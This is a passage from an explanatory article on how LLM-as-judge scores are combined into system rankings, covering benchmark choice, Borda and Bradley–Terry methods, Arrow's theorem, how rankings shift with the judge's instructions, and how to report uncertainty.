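A judge can become better at finding correct answers without becoming better at predicting what people prefer. In Shen and colleagues' study, GPT-4o used criteria written with sample answers, and its accuracy compared with a plain verdict rose by 11.2 points on JudgeBench but fell by 2.4 points on human preferences. Some of the sample answers came from Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the criteria may have contained correct solutions that GPT-4o wouldn't have found. That would help on JudgeBench but much less in choosing between two acceptable emails.

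Neither kind of test can replace the other. A user may vote for a persuasive answer that contains an error, and PPE gives a judge credit for predicting that vote. JudgeBench is therefore the better test for a developer who wants accurate answers, but one who wants to know which of two correct answers people find more useful needs human choices.

Labels from AI models cause a different problem, because they favor judges trained on similar labels. Suppose an AI teacher agrees with people on 75% of pairs. One judge is trained to copy the teacher and matches it on 90% of pairs. Another is trained on people's labels and matches people on 75% of pairs, and its mistakes are unrelated to the teacher's.

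| Judge | Agreement with teacher | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the teacher's labels | 90% | 70% |
| Trained on human labels | 62.5% | 75% |

If we tested judges against the teacher model's labels, we would pick the wrong judge by a wide margin. SaMer, which learned from GPT-4o's comparisons, fits this pattern because its lead over ArmoRM was larger at predicting GPT-4's choices than at predicting the human choices in Auto-J. ProbeRM also learned from AI grades, so its lead on pairs that professional teachers labeled is better evidence than a lead on AI labels would be.

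The choice of AI judge can also change a study's conclusion. In the research-plan experiment, human experts preferred the trained model's plans in 70% of comparisons. On the full set of machine-learning goals, Gemini 2.5 Pro preferred them in 80% of comparisons, GPT-5-Thinking in 62% and Claude Sonnet 4 in 52%. With Claude's labels alone, the training would have seemed to make almost no difference.

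## How do combined scores become a ranking of systems?

Once each response has a score, ranking the systems still requires combining the results over many prompts. Suppose a judge scores systems A and B from 1 to 5 for accuracy and clarity on three prompts, and each response's overall score is the mean of its accuracy and clarity scores.

| Prompt | A: accuracy, clarity | A: overall | B: accuracy, clarity | B: overall | Higher score |
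|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5, 5 | 5.0 | 2, 2 | 2.0 | A |
| 2 | 3, 3 | 3.0 | 4, 3 | 3.5 | B |
| 3 | 3, 4 | 3.5 | 4, 4 | 4.0 | B |
| Average | 3.67, 4.00 | 3.83 | 3.33, 3.00 | 3.17 | A |

A has the higher average, but B wins two of the three prompts. The average reflects the size of each lead, so A's three-point lead on the first prompt outweighs B's two half-point leads. Counting wins ignores the size of a lead. The average is the better measure if B's first answer is a serious failure, but if the judge misread that answer, counting wins reduces the error's effect on the ranking.

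### When the order of averaging matters

The order of averaging can change the result for non-linear rules, such as the minimum. It can change a weighted sum only if scores are missing or the weights vary from prompt to prompt, as they do in ArmoRM. Suppose the judge's clarity score for A's first answer is unreadable. Averaging the available scores for each prompt, and then averaging over prompts, still gives A 3.83. Averaging each criterion over prompts first gives 3.67 for accuracy and 3.50 for clarity, for a total of 3.58.

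Even when no scores are missing, the number of wins depends on whether you combine the criterion scores before comparing the systems. System B wins two prompts to one on the overall scores, but comparing the six pairs of criterion scores separately gives each system two wins, with two ties.

*What are the best systems?* (Colombo, Noiry and colleagues, 2022) compared three ways of combining scores into a ranking. It used nine datasets of machine-written text, such as summaries and translations, each scored by several metrics. The first method averaged the scores. The second ranked the systems on each text by each metric and added up all the ranks. The third added up the ranks for each metric separately, then combined the resulting rankings. On eight of the nine datasets, each of the three methods ranked a different system first.

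The two rank-based methods had a Kendall's correlation of −0.08 to 0.28 with each other. That is surprisingly low for methods that start from the same ranks, so the size of the disagreement needs an independent check.

### Scores, wins, ratings and ranks

| Method | What it adds up | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score | Overall scores | A few large differences can decide the result |
| Win rate | Comparisons won | The result depends on the opponents |
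| Bradley–Terry or Elo rating | Wins, adjusted for the strength of the opponent | It assumes that one number describes a system's strength |
| Borda count | Points for every system ranked lower | The result depends on which other systems take part |

The Bradley–Terry model used to train judges can also rate whole systems. The difference between two systems' ratings then determines how likely one is to beat the other. Elo ratings, which come from chess, use the same curve, scaled so that a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one.

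Such ratings correct for unequal opponents. Suppose A wins 50% of its comparisons with a strong system, while B wins 60% of its comparisons with a weak one. B has the higher win rate, but suppose the strong system also beats the weak one 80% of the time, which is odds of 4 to 1. The model rates A equal to the strong system, so A's odds against the weak one are also 4 to 1, while B's are 1.5 to 1. The model therefore gives A odds of 4/1.5 against B, or a 73% chance of winning, although the two were never compared directly.

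Many benchmarks compare every system with a single reference model instead. *The Progress Illusion* (Xu, Gaur and colleagues, 2025) tested this design on 55,000 human votes from Chatbot Arena. For each of ten reference models, it ranked the other systems by their win rate against that model. The Kendall correlation between these rankings and the official Bradley–Terry ranking was only 0.40 to 0.58. A very strong reference beats nearly all weak systems, so their win rates are all close to zero and do little to show which weak system is better.

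Win rates against a single reference model are also based on fewer votes than the full ranking, which should lower the correlation. But the worst reference, a GPT-4 model that the benchmark AlpacaEval also uses, had the most votes of the ten.

The Borda count uses only ranks. Among m systems, the one in rank r gets m − r points, so first place among four systems earns three points and last place earns none. In *Synthesizing Behaviorally-Grounded Reasoning Chains* (2025), judges rank the systems' answers to each query separately for accuracy, plausibility and relevance. The paper averages the Borda points over queries and then over the three criteria. Without ties, the Borda count ranks systems in the same order as their average win rates against all the others.

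Colombo and colleagues prefer ranks to mean scores because one measure with large numbers can dominate a mean. In their toy example, one of six tasks has scores from 10 to 15 and the rest have scores of 5 or less. The mean ranks three systems in the order A, B, C, while the sum of ranks gives C, B, A. Judge scores on a common scale have a milder form of this problem, since scores vary more on some criteria than on others.

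Changing the method mattered less on three established language benchmarks. The rankings from the mean and the Borda count had a Kendall's correlation of 0.82 to 0.92, and both methods put the same system first each time. However, one system on XTREME, a multilingual benchmark, fell from third place to sixth.

Colombo and colleagues also simulated 20 tasks and reversed the true order of the systems on some of them. Ranking by mean score failed once two to five tasks were reversed, while the best rank-based method failed only at ten or eleven. However, the gaps between systems were at least as large in the reversed tasks as in the genuine ones, which puts the mean at a disadvantage.

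### What Arrow's theorem rules out

*Vote'n'Rank* (Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2022) proposes using voting rules instead of average scores to rank systems. The systems are the candidates, and the voters can be prompts, tasks or criteria.

Zhang and Hardt (2024) give an example with nine tasks in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*. The table lists the systems from best to worst, before and after system D is added.

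| Number of tasks | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | A, B, C | A, B, D, C |
| 3 | B, C, A | B, D, C, A |
| 2 | C, A, B | C, A, B, D |
| Borda points | A 10, B 10, C 7 | A 16, B 19, C 9, D 10 |

A and B tie at first, but B wins once D joins, although no task has changed its order of A and B. D is worse than B on every task, so its arrival gives B extra points. (The paper credits A with 17 wins in the second case, but its rankings add up to 16.)

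Deciding each pair by majority vote avoids this problem but can produce a cycle. Here, A beats B on six of the nine tasks, B beats C on seven, and C beats A on five, so no system beats both of the others.

Kenneth Arrow, an economist, proved that every ranking-based rule has some such flaw. His theorem covers rules that turn the rankings of two or more voters into one ranking of three or more candidates. No such rule can meet all five of these conditions:

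- It accepts every possible combination of rankings.
- It always returns a consistent ranking, possibly with ties but never with a cycle.
- If every voter ranks A above B, so does the result.
- No single voter's strict preferences always decide the result.
- The order of A and B in the result depends only on how the voters order A and B.

The Borda count breaks Arrow's condition of independence of irrelevant alternatives, because the order of two systems can depend on where a third is ranked. Majority voting breaks transitivity, because it can rank system A above B, B above C, and C above A. Ranking systems by accuracy alone meets every condition except non-dictatorship, because a single criterion then decides the whole ranking.

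The theorem doesn't apply to averages of scores, as Zhang and Hardt point out. Adding D can't change the order of A's and B's mean scores. But averaging assumes that a point of accuracy is comparable with a point of clarity. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014), Arrow limited his framework to rankings because he thought that adding up different people's utilities made no sense. A developer who sets the weights decides how many points of clarity make up for a point of accuracy, and others can inspect and dispute that choice.

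Standardizing can bring back the dependence on other systems. If a developer divides each criterion's scores by their standard deviation across the systems in the table, adding a system changes the standard deviations and therefore the effective weights.

Arrow's theorem also doesn't establish how often a flaw will appear, because it requires a rule to handle every conceivable combination of rankings, and real criteria produce only some of them. In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) treated measures of accuracy, speed and answer length as voters on MMLU, a multiple-choice test with 57 subjects. They searched for failures among 23 language models and found majority cycles in 51 subjects. In 44 subjects, adding one model changed the Borda order of others.

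For smaller sets of three to five models, however, majority voting gave a consistent ranking 94% of the time, compared with 67% for random rankings. The ranking was always consistent when the voters were three measures of accuracy, but only 81% of the time when they were one measure of accuracy and two of efficiency. Criteria as closely correlated as those Feuer and colleagues found on Arena-Hard Auto should therefore rarely cause cycles, but only because each adds little information to the others.

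If there is a cycle, Gordienko and colleagues recommend reporting the smallest group in which each system beats every system outside the group. The developer can then choose from that group by the criterion that matters most for the application.

### The same answers under different instructions

A ranking also depends on the judge's instructions. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (Yorke, 2026) measured this effect in October 2026 with 500 Arena-Hard prompts and fixed answers from two models, GPT-4.1 mini and o3-mini. The judge, GPT-4.1, compared each pair of answers in both orders under eight versions of the instructions. Each version used one of two sets of criteria, required a verdict with or without reasoning, and included or omitted a sentence describing the task as coding assistance.

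GPT-4.1 mini's score runs from 0 to 100, and 50 means that the two models are equal. Its average ranged from 49.36 to 53.87 across the eight sets of instructions. The table compares four of these sets with the default. An outcome is a win, a loss or a tie on one prompt.

| Judge's instructions | Change in score | Outcomes that changed | Excess over reruns (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default, run again | – | 21.2% | – |
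| Coding description added | +0.47 | 23.3% | 3.8 |
| Criteria that put accuracy first | −0.49 | 26.9% | 6.7 |
| Verdict without reasoning | −4.09 | 41.6% | 28.2 |
| Accuracy first, without reasoning | −3.96 | 46.6% | 35.0 |

The last column subtracts the share of outcomes that change when the judge repeats the same instructions, averaged over the two sets compared. Changing the criteria altered more than a quarter of the outcomes, but most of that instability also occurred when the instructions were repeated. The score hardly moved because outcomes changed in both directions. Between the first two default runs, 56 prompts moved toward GPT-4.1 mini and 49 moved toward o3-mini.

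Asking for a verdict without reasoning had a much larger effect. Most of the changed outcomes became ties, and only 4.0% of prompts switched from one winner to the other. The instructions for this verdict also left out the request to write a reference answer and look for errors, so the missing reasoning may not be the only cause.

GPT-4.1 mini's rank varied between runs even when the instructions stayed the same. It placed 11th, 7th and 11th of 28 in three default runs, which were scored by Arena-Hard's own method against published results for 27 other models. Several neighboring models were within about two points of one another. A four-point drop could move GPT-4.1 mini down more places. But a fair leaderboard would judge every system under the new instructions, and the other scores might fall too.

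Yorke chose two nearly equal models, which makes changes more likely, and had no human labels to show which instructions were best. The judge also gave one verdict per comparison, so the study doesn't measure how stable separate criterion scores are.

Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, found fewer changes with ten systems of more varied quality. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged the same Arena-Hard answers ten times and changed 4.9% of its verdicts. The same systems made up the top three and the top five in every run. But once Ayyagari allowed for the limited number of prompts as well as the judge's inconsistency, four to six of the nine gaps between neighboring systems on the benchmarks were too small to show which system was better.

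Most of that uncertainty came from the choice of prompts, so running the judge again would barely reduce it. Replacing the judge mattered more than rerunning it. Gemini and two Claude Sonnet judges disagreed on the order of 18% to 29% of system pairs on Arena-Hard. A length limit cut off some answers, which may have affected these figures.

### Why a high correlation with people can mislead

Developers usually defend an automatic ranking by showing that it correlates with a human one. This test is easy to pass when the systems differ widely. Suppose 20 systems form ten pairs of near-equals, and the pairs are far apart in quality. A judge that always orders systems from different pairs correctly, but guesses at random within each pair, gets 180 of the 190 comparisons right, plus half of the other ten on average. Its expected Kendall's correlation is 180/190, or about 0.95, yet a developer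 can't use it to tell whether a small change to a model was an improvement.

Xu and colleagues found this pattern in widely used benchmarks. They compared each benchmark's ranking with Chatbot Arena's, first for all pairs of systems and then only for pairs whose benchmark scores were close. They counted scores as close if they were within 2 points, a typical improvement in recent research papers, or within 0.5 points for MT-Bench, which uses a scale from 1 to 10.

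| Benchmark | Kendall's correlation, all pairs | Close pairs | Close pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0, adjusted for length | 0.869 | 0.196 | about 60% |
| Arena-Hard | 0.773 | 0.207 | about 60% |
| MixEval-Hard | 0.867 | 0.076 | about 54% |
| MT-Bench | 0.788 | 0.349 | about 67% |

The last column is (1 + τ)/2, ignoring ties, where τ is the correlation for close pairs. For AlpacaEval, this correlation rises to 0.517 for pairs within 5 points and 0.730 for pairs within 10.

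Some of this drop is unavoidable because human rankings are also uncertain when two systems are nearly equal, so even a perfect judge would sometimes disagree with them. The low figures make a two-point gain on these benchmarks weak evidence that people will prefer the new system, but they don't prove that the judges are poor.

Using several reference models may help, but the evidence is weak. WildBench, which averages the results against three references, reached a correlation of 0.455 for pairs within 2 points, while each reference alone gave a correlation between −0.43 and 0. Eight correct and three incorrect pairs would give 0.455, so the result may be based on very few pairs. Using three references also triples the number of comparisons the judge must make. When Xu and colleagues spread AlpacaEval's usual number of comparisons over several references, the results didn't consistently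 improve.

### What to report with a ranking

A reader needs the criterion scores beside the total. The table shows two systems with equal weights on accuracy and clarity.

| System | Accuracy | Clarity | Total | Leads when accuracy's weight is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 4.2 | 3.6 | 3.90 | above 62.5% |
| Q | 3.9 | 4.1 | 4.00 | below 62.5% |

The report should include the formula, the weights, the order of combination, and the rules for ties and missing scores. For rankings based on comparisons, it should also name the opponents. Yorke's results are a reason to also publish the judge's full instructions and the results of a rerun with nothing changed.

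Each lead of one system over another needs an uncertainty interval. Suppose the evaluation used 400 prompts, and the difference between Q's and P's total scores has a standard deviation of 1.2 across prompts. The standard error of the average difference is 1.2/√400 = 0.06. Q's lead of 0.10 has a 95% interval from about −0.02 to 0.22, so the data don't establish which system is better. Halving the interval's width would take 1,600 prompts.

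For more complicated rules, a developer can repeatedly resample the prompts with replacement and recompute the ranking each time. Each sample should keep all the systems' scores on a prompt together. When Gordienko and colleagues did this for MMLU rankings without cycles, the original winner still beat every other model in 87% of the samples, but the whole ranking stayed the same in only 76%.

These intervals assume the weights are right, so the weights need a separate check. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) drew 2,000 random sets of weights for its three measures, ranked four judges with each set, and reported how often each judge took each place. GPT-5.4-mini came first in nearly every draw because it was best on all three measures. Which judge came last depended on how the study counted unreadable verdicts.

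If every weight is equally likely, P leads Q in 37.5% of draws, but those draws include weights nobody would defend, such as 2% for accuracy. If the people who will use the ranking agree that accuracy should get between 40% and 70% of the weight, P leads in only a quarter of that range.

Even moderate changes of weight can substantially change the ranking when the tests disagree. Zhang and Hardt searched for the most damaging random errors to add to each test's answer key. Such errors shrink the gaps between systems on that test, which affects the ranking in the same way as lowering the test's weight. On OpenLLM, a leaderboard that averages six tests, weights that differed by at most a factor of two reversed the order of 13% of the pairs among 100 models and moved one model about 45 places.
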